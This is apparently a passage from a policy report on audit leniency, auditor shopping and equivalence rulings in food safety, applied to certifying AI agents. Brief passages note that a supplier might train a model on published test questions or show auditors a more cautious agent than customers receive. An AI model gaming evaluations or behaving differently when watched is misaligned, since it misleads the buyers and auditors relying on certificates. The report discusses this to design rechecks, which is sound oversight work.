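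Wang gives the example of a Californian meat producer that had held top audit grades since 2013. In 2019, investigators traced some of the beef in a *Salmonella* outbreak to this company. The outbreak hospitalized nine people and killed one. Several years of good grades from similar audits were weaker evidence than they must have seemed, though one case doesn't show that audits are useless.

Sending the same inspector back may also reduce independence. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited about 11% fewer violations on return visits to an establishment than on their first visit, even though the return visits lasted slightly longer. Perhaps familiar inspectors become more lenient or stop noticing things. The establishment may also have learned what that inspector cared about and fixed it.

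Some errors are closer to random, and a second audit is good at catching them. An inspector who missed a dirty freezer because it was late in the day might well have found it the next morning, as might a colleague. But avoiding the late inspection would be cheaper than paying for a second one.

### Whether repeated audits improved plants

Audits might also make a plant safer by changing how its staff work, even if the auditor finds little. Wang tested this for American meat and poultry plants certified under SQF or BRC. Government inspectors work in these plants during operation, so their records provide a measure of hygiene that doesn't depend on the certification auditors.

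Plants gradually complied better with the government's sanitary requirements after their first SQF audit, but not after their first BRC audit. The later audits that plants need to keep their certificates had no significant effect under either scheme. Wang also found that better audit grades were associated with better hygiene practices, but not with better results in government tests of products for dangerous bacteria.

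This result counts against the view that each repeated audit pushes a plant to improve, but less strongly against the view that audits stop plants from getting worse. If staff keep standards up all year because they know an auditor will return, little would change in the months around the audit, and a study of those months would find no effect. Testing that explanation would require cancelling the audits at some plants and observing what happened.

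Ibanez and Toffel, however, cite studies of other inspections in which working conditions improved from one inspection to the next, as establishments dealt with the problems found each time. So the absence of an effect in meat plants may not apply elsewhere, and it can't be assumed for AI companies, many of which are being audited for the first time.

Customers' own audits are perhaps the ones most worth keeping. GFSI's board saw a discrepancy between these and certification audits, which suggests that at least one kind of audit provides information that the other doesn't. A customer's auditor also works for the party that suffers if the food is unsafe, and may look at things that no certification checklist includes.

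### The load on AI suppliers

The schemes' timetables show the minimum number of assessments an AI supplier goes through. A company with both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate for one agent has about six outside assessments a year: an audit for each certificate and four rounds of technical tests. Fieldguide, which also has a SOC 2 report, must have more. Six is well below the 20 food audits, but those were for customers, and the timetables leave out checks by an AI supplier's customers.

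The four rounds of tests are probably the last thing to cut, because they work differently from the two audits. But a second test laboratory adds much less if it uses the same published questions as the first, since it will mostly confirm the first result and a supplier that has trained its model on those questions will pass both tests.

The food industry does not know whether recognition reduced audits. AI schemes could avoid this problem by counting assessments before they start to recognise one another. For each assessment, including customers' own reviews, suppliers would need to record who asked for it and how many working days it took.

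Scheme owners could also measure how much a second audit adds. They could have two teams assess the same agents without seeing each other's results, then count how many of the second team's findings were new. Suppose each team finds 20 faults and 16 of them are the same. The second audit has added four faults, and a customer can decide whether finding them is worth the price, which it may well be if they are serious. Two teams with the same training and the same checklist would also overlook the same faults, so a large overlap wouldn't show that they had found nearly everything.

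## How to stop schemes and auditors competing on leniency

Once buyers accept several certificates as equal, suppliers have a reason to look for the easiest one. A certificate can be easy to get because the scheme requires little or because the auditor overlooks a lot. Benchmarking deals mainly with schemes that require little. The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

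### Why recognition favours the easier certificate

Suppose a strict certificate costs the AI agent's supplier €60,000, including the work needed to pass, and a lenient one costs €35,000. Buyers know the difference, so the strict certificate is worth €100,000 to the supplier in extra sales and the lenient one €50,000. The supplier gains €40,000 from the strict certificate and €15,000 from the lenient one, so it picks the strict one even though nobody requires it.

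The owner of a benchmark then recognises both schemes, and buyers begin to treat the two certificates as interchangeable. Both are now worth 100, so the supplier switches to the lenient one. The benchmark's owner could respond by setting minimum requirements that raise the cost of the lenient certificate to 50.

| | Gain from strict certificate | Gain from lenient certificate | Supplier picks |
|---|---|---|---|
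| No recognition | 100 − 60 = 40 | 50 − 35 = 15 | Strict |
| Recognition without a floor | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 35 = 65 | Lenient |
| Recognition with a floor | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Lenient |

Even with a minimum standard, suppliers will nearly always buy the cheaper of two certificates that the market values equally, so most will end up with one that only just meets the minimum. That minimum therefore determines how much safety the whole system provides, however good the strictest scheme is.

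Buyers probably wouldn't keep paying 100 for certificates that mostly came from the lenient scheme. Without a floor, the value of any recognised certificate would fall towards 50. Suppliers would then lose 10 on a strict certificate, so even those that wanted to prove their agents were safer would stop buying it. With the floor, a recognised certificate might be worth about 80, if value rises with cost at the same rate as between the two original schemes. A supplier would then gain 30, less than the original 40 but twice the 15 it would gain without a floor.

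Buyers can still make the strict certificate the better choice by paying extra for it. Without a floor, they would have to pay more than 25 extra, the difference in cost between the two certificates, but with the floor they need to pay only more than 10. A floor therefore also makes it cheaper to reward strictness above it, provided that buyers can see which schemes are stricter.

The table leaves out the saving that justifies recognition. If the bank asked for the lenient certificate and the hospital for the strict one, the supplier would pay 95 for both. Recognition with the floor cuts this to 50, a saving of 45, but the hospital gets a certificate worth 20 less than the one it wanted. Without the floor, the supplier saves 60 and the hospital loses 50, so the hospital's loss offsets most of the saving. Neither loss figure includes the share of the risk that patients bear.

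### When competition between schemes raises standards

Economists call the search for a sympathetic certifier "forum shopping". *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a seller who picks a certifier, which gives its opinion before users decide whether to buy. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more users or lets the seller charge more, so sellers have a reason to choose tough certifiers. Recognition weakens this incentive, because a tough certifier is still harder to satisfy but its approval no longer persuades buyers more than a lenient one's.

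A lenient certifier doesn't always mean a bad product. In the model, sellers with more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers, presumably because they need less help persuading buyers. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole's *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* found a similar pattern in technical standards, where higher-quality standards tended to go to standard-setting bodies friendlier to their sponsors. This is some reassurance to a buyer who can judge quality independently, but less to a hospital that can't tell how often an agent gets doses wrong.

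Fischer and Lyon, in *Competing Environmental Labels*, model two schemes that choose their own strictness. An environmental group runs one to get as much improvement as possible, and an industry association runs the other to earn profits for its members. A firm that meets a standard of level *s* pays *θs*, where *θ* is its own cost per unit of improvement, and can charge ln(1 + *s*) more for its product. It seeks a label only if the extra price exceeds the cost. In their example, *θ* is spread evenly across firms between 0.1 and 1.1. Multiplying each standard by the share of firms that meet it gives the total improvement.

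| Labels on offer | Standard | Share of firms | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's only | 9.00 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.00 and 1.53 | 8.4% and 42.3% | 1.40 |

When the industry label enters the market, the environmental group keeps its standard but loses almost half of its firms. The industry label is weaker than it would have been as the only label. But it attracts many firms that previously had no label, and in this example their improvement exactly makes up for the loss.

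In the simulations, a second label did harm when most firms had similar costs, because the two labels then competed for the same firms. It helped when only a few firms could improve cheaply, because most firms couldn't have afforded to meet a strict label. Fischer and Lyon therefore suggest that competing labels may help in a young industry and that fewer labels may be better later. By this argument, an easier AI scheme beside a strict one could be useful for now if few suppliers can yet meet the strict one.

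These results assume that buyers understand exactly what each label means, and a benchmark that presents unequal schemes as equal undermines that assumption. In the example, the firm with the lowest costs gains 1.40 from the strict label and 0.78 from the industry's. If buyers paid as much for the industry's label as for the strict one, the firm would gain 2.15 from the industry's label and would switch, as would every other firm. Once buyers noticed, the market would be much as if only the industry's label existed, with about a third less improvement.

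Heyes and Martin's *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* reaches a more optimistic result, in which competition among a fixed number of campaigning groups raises standards. New groups offering new labels lower them, however. Heyes and Martin also find that in many settings firms adopt too many labels, each of them too strict. The first result may not carry over to AI, because most AI scheme owners aren't campaigning groups. The finding about new entrants seems more relevant, since recognition under a benchmark gives a new scheme instant credibility. In 2024 GFSI made it easier for new schemes to apply, which makes its minimum requirements more important.

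### How food firms choose their auditors

Even if every scheme were equally strict, suppliers could still shop for auditors within a scheme. Bar and Zheng (2019), in *Choosing Certifiers*, studied this among food manufacturers that were certified under the same standard, BRCGS, but could choose their certification body.

Bar and Zheng measured how lenient a certification body looked to potential clients by the share of high grades it had awarded in the months before an audit. Manufacturers were more likely to choose bodies with a higher share. They also preferred nearby bodies and tended to return to the one that had audited them the previous year.

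*Strategic Selection of Certifiers* (Bar and Zheng, 2015), a preliminary draft, explains why a manufacturer might prefer a lenient auditor. The manufacturer pays for the audit and the auditor's travel, and has to correct every problem the auditor finds before it gets a certificate. A lenient auditor therefore saves it money and gives it a better grade to show customers. Among the American sites in the draft, about 88% of passing grades were A.

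A high share of A grades doesn't prove leniency, because some certification bodies may attract better factories. The tendency of good sellers to use friendly certifiers would produce the same pattern. Bar and Zheng's result is about what clients prefer, so it doesn't show that any certification body lowered its grading in response. It does show that a body could expect more business if it graded more generously. That is a bad incentive to leave in place, and benchmarking schemes against each other wouldn't remove it, because every factory in the study was already using the same scheme.

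### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required independent pollution audits of certain factories since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications and must renew their approval every two years. A team can audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator can disqualify an auditor for false reports.

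These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four parts:

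- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants. Auditors had reported 7% of the plants as over the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

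Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with honest ones. The auditors' readings still clustered below the limit more than the engineers' did, so some false reporting remained.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above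 the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits gave the plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was prepared to act on the reports.

The researchers introduced the parts of the system together, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also seemed to become more accurate at ordinary plants soon after engineers rechecked one of their readings, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

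Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants can still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency wins business. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. This reasoning is persuasive and counts against adopting only the cheapest part.

### What two outbreaks show about audits

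In 2008 an auditor paid by the Peanut Corporation of America rated the company's plant in Georgia "superior". The auditor didn't have to test for *Salmonella*, and the audit didn't reveal that the company's own tests had repeatedly found it. Contaminated peanut products then made more than 700 people ill, and health officials linked the outbreak to nine deaths. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants and declined to buy from it.

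Jensen Farms, which grew cantaloupes in Colorado, scored 96 out of 100 in an audit in July 2011. The auditor noted that the water used to wash the melons contained no disinfectant, but took no swabs for *Listeria*. Government investigators later found the bacterium on packing equipment that was hard to clean. The *Listeria* outbreak made 147 people ill, and 33 of them died.

A supplier with a high audit score can still sell deadly food. The melon farm's score also shows the danger of adding up points, because good marks on many minor matters can outweigh a failure that kills people. A floor requirement for clean wash water would have prevented that if the auditor had enforced it. In the peanut case, the customer's own inspectors did better than the audit the supplier bought.

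The cases don't show that benchmarking failed, because neither audit was for a GFSI-recognised certificate. They also don't show that the auditors went easy on a paying client, since an honest auditor who takes no swabs will also miss bacteria. People remember these two audits because of what followed, so we can't use them to estimate how often high-scoring audits miss something serious.

### The accusations against Delve

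The same suspicion has arisen in IT security. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (March 2026) reported an anonymous accusation that Delve, a startup that sells compliance automation software, had fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers describe themselves as former customers and say that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors.

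Inc. reports that Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Delve later removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. An executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university site summarising TechCrunch's coverage.

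The use of a template could explain a lot, since a grammatical error in the template would appear in every report, but it would be a poor explanation for identical findings. The accusers also allege that draft reports contained conclusions written in advance, which is more serious because an auditor should not have a conclusion before testing.

The dispute matters for recognition even while the facts are in doubt, because some AI schemes, including STAR for AI, build on these documents. An AI certificate could therefore be based on a worthless security report without the AI scheme's owner noticing. A software vendor whose product steers companies towards an auditor is also another business with a reason to prefer quick, easy audits.

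### What each remedy can do

Floor requirements are the main defence against lenient schemes, but they are much weaker against lenient auditors. In the numerical example, a floor that costs 50 to meet has no effect on safety if an auditor passes a supplier that has done only 35 worth of work. Gujarat's legal pollution limits were such a floor, and auditors certified plants that exceeded them. A benchmark therefore needs floor requirements for how a scheme owner controls its auditors as well as for what suppliers must do.

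Assigning auditors most directly addresses the problem that Bar and Zheng found. The assignment needn't be completely random. Manufacturers had good reasons to want a nearby auditor, and an AI supplier needs one who understands agents, so a scheme owner could draw at random from the qualified firms in a region. AIUC-1 already has at least seven audit firms, which is enough for a draw. Audit firms would probably object, because assignment would make it harder for them to sell a supplier several certificates together. Suppliers would lose some convenience, and a new auditor would take longer to understand their systems.

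Paying auditors from a pool stops clients from withholding payment or haggling over the fee. On its own it does little, because a supplier that still chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. The fee also has to cover the work. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a levy to fund one. Scheme owners already collect fees from certified companies, so they could probably add the cost of audits to those fees.

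The Gujarat experiment gives only indirect support for surprise visits, because the auditors made appointments under both systems and only the engineers' rechecks came without warning. An appointment lets a factory run its pollution controls properly just for that day. An AI supplier could similarly give the auditor a more cautious version of its agent than customers get. A tester could guard against this by using an ordinary customer account, at a time the supplier doesn't know, and comparing the results with those from the official test.

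Random rechecks have better evidence behind them and needn't cost much. If a recheck costs as much as the original audit, repeating one audit in five adds 20%, so three customers sharing an audit would pay for the equivalent of 1.2 audits instead of three. GFSI's monitoring relies on reviewing audit records, which would not have exposed plausible but invented pollution readings. Rechecks work best on things a second person can measure, such as how often an agent gives a wrong dose. The second tester has to use the same version of the agent, so the supplier should keep a copy. It's harder to recheck an interview about company policy, though a second auditor could at least confirm that the records exist.

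Publishing results can discourage leniency or encourage it, depending on which results are published. BRCGS makes most of its grades public, so buyers can see how a factory did, but factories can also see which certification bodies give the most A grades. In the 2015 draft, about 7% of sites had chosen to keep their information private, and those sites had slightly fewer As. Publishing how often each auditor's findings are confirmed on recheck would be more useful, because buyers could favour accurate auditors and clients would learn less about which auditors are generous.

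Refusals are also worth recording. Otherwise, a supplier that fails a strict scheme can apply to an easier one without its customers learning of the failure. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain in *Fear of Rejection?* why certifiers may prefer not to disclose rejections. Applicants want to avoid the stigma, and secrecy can also increase the certifier's market power. A scheme owner might lose applicants to its rivals if it were the only one to publish refusals, so publication makes more sense as a condition of recognition that applies to every scheme. Scheme owners could start by sharing refusals with one another in confidence, which would limit the stigma for suppliers that failed over something minor.

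Liability has the weakest evidence of these remedies, since none of the studies above tests it. In principle, an auditor who has to pay for the harm caused by a careless audit has a reason to be strict even with a good client. But an injured patient would have to show that a better audit would have prevented the injury, and a small audit firm might not have enough money or insurance to pay. IANS warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. That risk gives a buyer like the hospital a reason to ask who chose the auditor and whether anyone rechecks the work, but also a reason to keep doing its own audits.

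## Whether equivalence rulings kept food safety requirements intact

A government that rules a foreign food safety system equivalent to its own relies on the other country's inspectors and lets them enforce different rules. The United States began doing this for meat in 1989, when a trade agreement declared the American and Canadian inspection systems equivalent. Later rulings let exporters replace individual requirements, such as having government inspectors examine slaughtered animals' organs. Border inspectors, auditors and campaigners have since collected some evidence on how well the replacements worked.

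### The legal test

Under Article 4 of the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, an importing country must accept an exporting country's measures as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, provided the exporting country objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importing country's "appropriate level" of protection. The exporting country must also give reasonable access for inspection and testing, according to the text reproduced by FAO, the UN's food agency.

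The importing country chooses its own level of protection, so in principle an equivalence ruling can't lower it. But the agreement doesn't protect the particular rules that the country uses to reach that level.

The test works best for requirements with measurable results. For example, if a country requires a chlorine rinse to keep *Salmonella* on carcasses below a certain rate, an exporter that uses hot water can show that its own rate is as low. The test is much harder to apply to a rule that government employees must do the inspections. That rule helps to find diseased meat, but it also stops a company from judging its own products, and there is no standard way to measure that independence.

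Codex Alimentarius' *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003), known as CXG 53, set out a procedure for deciding whether one food safety measure can replace another. The exporting country picks the requirement it wants to replace and asks the importing country what it is for. The importing country explains which risk the requirement addresses and specifies, as precisely as possible, an objective basis for comparing it with the proposed replacement. The exporting country then submits evidence, which may include a risk assessment, and the importing country decides.

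Under these guidelines, a comparison of specific requirements, such as laboratory tests, is likely to be quantitative, while a comparison of laws and agencies is likely to be qualitative. A country can express its level of protection in words alone, in which case whether another country achieves the same level may be a matter of opinion, even if the procedure is careful.

The importing country must give its reasons if it refuses to recognize equivalence, but the same step of the procedure does not require it to explain an acceptance. Elsewhere, the guidelines do call for transparency and consultation with interested parties.

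In 2023 Codex adopted further guidelines, CXG 101, on judging a country's whole food control system. They allow one country to recognise another's system without being recognised in return. Codex now wants to merge its equivalence texts into one, but delegates sent the draft back for more work in September 2024, according to Leprêtre, a food regulation specialist at a law firm.

Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt (2024) acknowledge in *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems* that countries make little use of these texts. They cite research that found specific commitments on equivalence in only about 20% of trade agreements. The three, who have all held senior posts at Codex, blame a lack of trust and political will, and protectionism disguised as concern about standards. That is probably part of the explanation, but an importing country can also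 honestly doubt that a different system is as safe.

### How the US Department of Agriculture decides

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, rules on equivalence for meat, poultry and egg products. Its *Equivalence Process Guidance* lists six steps, from a written request to a final rule, and its *Determining Initial and Reinstating the Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems* gives the details.

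A foreign government that wants to export fills in a questionnaire on six subjects: government oversight, legal authority and food safety rules, sanitation, hazard analysis, tests for chemical residues, and tests for microbes. FSIS staff and subject experts have 120 working days to review the answers and supporting documents once they are in English.

If the documents look adequate, an auditor visits government offices, laboratories and plants to check that the system works as described. In a large country the auditor visits only some of the plants, mainly those that make large volumes of higher-risk products. FSIS may need more than one audit to confirm that the country has corrected earlier problems. It then proposes a rule adding the country to the list of eligible exporters, responds to public comments, and issues a final rule if it is still satisfied.

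From then on, the foreign government decides which of its plants may export. American inspectors check every shipment's condition, certificates and labels on arrival, but examine or test the meat itself only in randomly selected lots.

FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems* describes the checks that follow an equivalence ruling. The country must update its answers every year and send its latest test results. FSIS audits it at least once every three years, or every two if it is a high priority. When border inspectors find a public health violation, FSIS asks the foreign government to investigate and report what it will change. FSIS may re-examine whether the system is still equivalent if violations form a pattern or if one suggests an imminent threat.

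FSIS has more discretion than GFSI, whose benchmark a scheme must meet in full. An FSIS reviewer who finds that a country fails one criterion can still pass it on the subject as a whole, after considering the effect on public health. This avoids stopping a country's exports over something trivial, but it means that not every criterion is a minimum requirement.

A country already on the list can also ask to change a single requirement, but must ask before making the change, according to FSIS's *Individual Sanitary Measure (ISM) Equivalence Determinations* (2022). Reviewers identify the purpose of the corresponding American requirement and ask for data to compare the proposed requirement with it. The process ends with an internal memo and a letter to the foreign government, with no proposed rule or comment period. A country could therefore replace several requirements one at a time with much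 less public scrutiny than it faced when it joined the list.

### Company employees in Australian meat plants

Conventional meat inspection requires government inspectors to examine the heads, organs and carcasses of slaughtered animals. In 1996 Australia asked to replace this requirement with a system in which meat companies' own employees would do part of the work.

FSIS's *Australia's Meat Safety Enhancement Program; Notice of Affirmation of Equivalence Decision* (2011) says that FSIS rejected the program's first version because it didn't provide enough government oversight, and accepted a revised version in 1999. Company employees with the same training as government inspectors would examine heads and organs. Government vets would inspect the live animals, verify the employees' work and decide what to do with diseased carcasses. Australia also assured FSIS that a government inspector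 at the end of the line would check every carcass for faeces.

FSIS made this ruling before it had any results from field trials. The first beef plant volunteered for a trial in 2006 and went through two periods of about six weeks each, with further data collected afterwards. In the first period, it did better than the average of eight conventional plants that Australia had chosen as its best performers. In the second, officials twice found faeces, stomach contents or milk on carcasses, and blamed wet weather that had left the cattle dirty.

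FSIS concluded in 2011 that the system was equivalent, and Australia began extending it to every beef, sheep and goat plant that could export to the United States.

The comparison with the eight best plants was demanding, but the samples were small. Even if every sample is clean, the true contamination rate could be above zero. The last column shows the highest rate at which every sample would still be clean at least 5% of the time.

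| Check on the trial plant | Result | Contamination rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* samples, first trial period | 0 of 300 positive | Up to 1% |
| *E. coli* O157:H7 samples in Australia | 0 of 65 positive | Up to 5% |
| Lots examined at the US border | 0 of 32 failed | Up to 9% |
| Lots tested for *E. coli* O157:H7 at the US border | 0 of 12 positive | Up to 22% |

The notice also seems to contain an arithmetic error. In the 19 weeks after the second trial period, two of 479 samples from the plant tested positive for *Salmonella*. FSIS reported this as 0.01%, well below the 0.12% at the eight conventional plants, but two in 479 is 0.42%. That is under the American limit of 1%. A plant with a true rate of 0.12% would also produce two or more positives about one time in nine, so the result doesn't support the claim that the trial plant was better, though it doesn't show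 that the plant was worse.

The bigger weakness is that FSIS approved a whole country's system largely on the results of one plant. The plant had volunteered, it had to perform well to take part, and its managers knew that two governments were watching. FSIS partly dealt with this by planning extra border checks on meat from the next plants to join.

Critics also questioned the performance standards for Australian beef, which FSIS had taken from its own pilot of a similar system in American pig plants. Food Safety News' *Food & Water Watch raises concerns over meat imports from Australia* (2013) reports that Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group, objected that the 2011 decision relied on a pilot in only five plants. According to the group, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the pilot lacked adequate oversight. If a foreign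 system has to match a domestic pilot, a ruling of equivalence is little evidence that either is as safe as the inspection it replaced.

### What happened at the border afterwards

Food & Water Watch's *Letter to Supplement Open Petition No. 14-03* (2021) reports border data obtained through a freedom of information request. American inspectors refused Australian meat because of faeces or stomach contents four times in 2018 and 11 times in 2020. The group called this a near tripling and asked FSIS to revoke the equivalence ruling.

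The comparison leaves out 2019. According to the letter, there were 12 such refusals in 2019 and 2020 together, so there can have been only about one in 2019. Counts of four, one and 11 vary too much to show a trend, though 11 is a worrying number.

The letter doesn't report how many lots inspectors examined each year, and more inspections would produce more refusals even if the meat were equally clean. The zero-tolerance refusals in those two years totaled 294,621 pounds of meat, while Australia sent about 760 million pounds in 2019 alone. But inspectors re-examine only a small share of imports, as Food & Water Watch points out, so they probably missed more contaminated meat than they caught.

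The letter's best evidence comes from the Australian government. According to the minutes of a June 2021 meeting, rejections at the American border had risen significantly between April 2020 and March 2021. Officials told all the plants to review their controls, announced extra checks and audited their corrections. The minutes record that rejections then fell back to the long-term average. So there was a real problem, and the border checks seem to have led Australia to deal with it.

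The same minutes record that the inspectors' union alleged workers at one plant were scraping faeces off carcasses, and that an official agreed to look into it. The union also asked what American law required on full coverage by government inspectors, but the department didn't have the legislation to hand. Officials running a system under a foreign country's ruling ought to be able to look up its conditions quickly, though none of this proves that anyone broke them.

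An FSIS audit in 2018 found another problem at an Australian pig plant, which checked only every other carcass for faeces and other contamination because the line moved too fast to check them all. The 2011 ruling covered cattle, sheep and goats, so this wasn't necessarily a failure of the system the ruling approved, but it suggests that a requirement to check every carcass also needs a limit on line speed.

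The EU reached the opposite conclusion about the Australian system. According to Food Poisoning Bulletin's *EU Rejects Australian Privatized Meat Inspection System*, EU auditors objected that inspectors employed by the meat companies had a conflict of interest and didn't meet the EU's legal definition of an official auxiliary. The two decisions are compatible because the EU looked at who employed the inspectors, while FSIS looked mainly at how clean the meat was. A regulator that considers independence essential has to make it a separate requirement, because good test results can't show that inspectors are independent.

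Food & Water Watch first petitioned FSIS in June 2014, asking it to revoke its rulings on the Australian system and on systems in Canada and New Zealand. Four days later, the head of Australia's inspection system asked FSIS to modify its ruling, according to *Australian Government Letter Supports Food & Water Watch Claims* by Hauter, who runs the campaign group. In May 2025, FSIS's *Citizen's Petition to Revoke Equivalency Determinations* (2014) still listed the petition as "Receipt Acknowledged".

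Current guidance from Australia's Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry still allows company employees to carry out inspections. Depending on what importing countries require, inspectors may be department officials or authorised officers who work for the plant or for an approved provider.

Other Australian requests were easier to judge. In 2007, FSIS accepted the country's programme for testing raw beef for *E. coli* O157. According to AMPC, which does research for Australian meat processors, the case for the programme included evidence that the bacterium was rare in Australia. Regulators can settle this kind of claim in an equivalence ruling because a laboratory can measure how common a bacterium is.

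In April 2025 Australia announced that the United States had also accepted a different procedure for inspecting the jaw muscles of cattle. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *United States acceptance of Australian post-mortem procedures for beef masticatory muscles* (2025) warns that this doesn't apply to beef for the EU, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. A plant that supplies all these markets may therefore need two procedures, so the ruling may save it less than it seems.

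### The open border with Canada

In the Canadian case, the requirement at issue was border inspection. In February 1990 the two governments proposed a one-year experiment in which they would stop inspecting meat at the border and rely on each other's inspections at the plant.

In *The WTO Comes to Dinner*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Bottari and DePalma (2003) describe how an American meat inspector, Bill Lehman, publicly accused USDA of letting contaminated Canadian meat into the country unchecked. Press reports and congressional investigations followed, and USDA abandoned the open border. Some FSIS officials had told the GAO that they doubted the experiment was legal without an act of Congress.

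This account comes from opponents of equivalence and includes no contamination rates. Better figures would be hard to find because the experiment would have stopped the inspections that produce them. Dropping border checks saves a country money but removes its main independent evidence about whether the decision was right.

USDA kept a reduced form of inspection in which Canadian inspectors chose the carcasses that American inspectors would examine, so an inspector who wanted to look good could pick clean ones. Bottari and DePalma report criticism that inspection rates under this system fell as low as 0.02%, and that FSIS's auditors visited as few as 2% of Canadian plants. By 2003, the two countries hadn't agreed on whether their rules for *E. coli* testing were equivalent, but trade continued.

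FSIS still audits Canada. Its *Final Report of an Audit Conducted of Canada* (2023) appeared in June, almost seven months after the auditors finished their visit. A report published that late can inform the next round of checks, but it is too late to warn buyers about a current problem.

### Brazil's loss of access for raw beef

The dispute over Brazil was more about whether the country enforced its rules than about a difference in the rules. In 2017 the United States stopped accepting raw Brazilian beef after repeatedly rejecting shipments at the border. Brazil stayed on the list of eligible countries, and American inspectors re-inspected all meat products arriving from Brazil.

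That December, Food & Water Watch petitioned for Brazil's removal from the list. According to FSIS's summary of the petition (FSIS, 2017), the group cited problems that FSIS's own audits had found over 16 years and corruption that Brazilian law enforcement had uncovered. The group also argued that inspecting every shipment undermined the equivalence system. This is a good point, because an importing country that has to inspect everything is no longer relying on the exporting country's system.

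FSIS (2020) refused the request in February 2020. Food & Water Watch (2020) replied that the agency had made a "mockery" of equivalence.

Inspecting everything is still a sensible emergency measure. It protects consumers while the exporting country makes corrections, and it is much quicker than removing a country from the list, which requires a change in regulations. It is harder to defend if it continues for years, because the importing country then pays for most of the work its ruling was supposed to save. The 16 years of audit findings are more troubling, if the petition described them fairly. They would mean that FSIS's audits found problems in time but FSIS did too little about them until the border rejections.

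### The charge that equivalence weakened the law

Until 1995, American regulations required foreign meat inspection to be "equal to" the domestic system. The United States then replaced that phrase with "equivalent" to match the WTO agreement. Bottari and DePalma argue that the new wording let officials replace requirements that Congress had passed, often with little public notice. They object that Mexico remained eligible to export meat to the United States year after year while companies paid its meat inspectors, although American law required government inspection.

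They also argue that paperwork had replaced inspection. The United States used to approve individual plants, but now it approves governments, which approve the plants. The number of full-time American import inspectors stayed at 75 between 1997 and 2001, while imports grew by almost half, from 2.5 billion to 3.7 billion pounds.

USDA holds that a different procedure is acceptable if it protects public health equally well. FSIS officials described the shift from compliance to equivalence as an obligation under the WTO agreement, and the agency's instructions put the burden of proof on the foreign government. FSIS (2013) argues that basing the scope and frequency of audits and border checks on a country's performance lets it focus on the riskiest systems.

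That last argument is reasonable, but how FSIS made the change supports the complaint about public notice. According to Food Engineering (2013), U.S. Representative Rosa DeLauro complained that FSIS had fundamentally changed how it checks equivalence, apparently several years earlier, without publishing a notice or asking for comments.

The two sides partly disagree about what the law is for. If Congress required government inspectors only to ensure clean meat, then equally clean meat from another system meets that purpose. If it also wanted inspectors who don't depend on the company for their pay, then some rulings gave up a requirement, even if the meat was just as clean. On the second reading, Bottari and DePalma are right about Mexico, and they would have much the same objection to Australia's system. Bottari and DePalma don't show that either country's meat made more people ill.

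### What USDA's inspector general found

The USDA Office of Inspector General examined whether FSIS was carrying out its own checks. In 2000, it reported that FSIS had declared six countries equivalent before completing on-site audits. It issued three more reports on imported meat over the next eight years and then followed up on its recommendations, some of which FSIS had not fully carried out.

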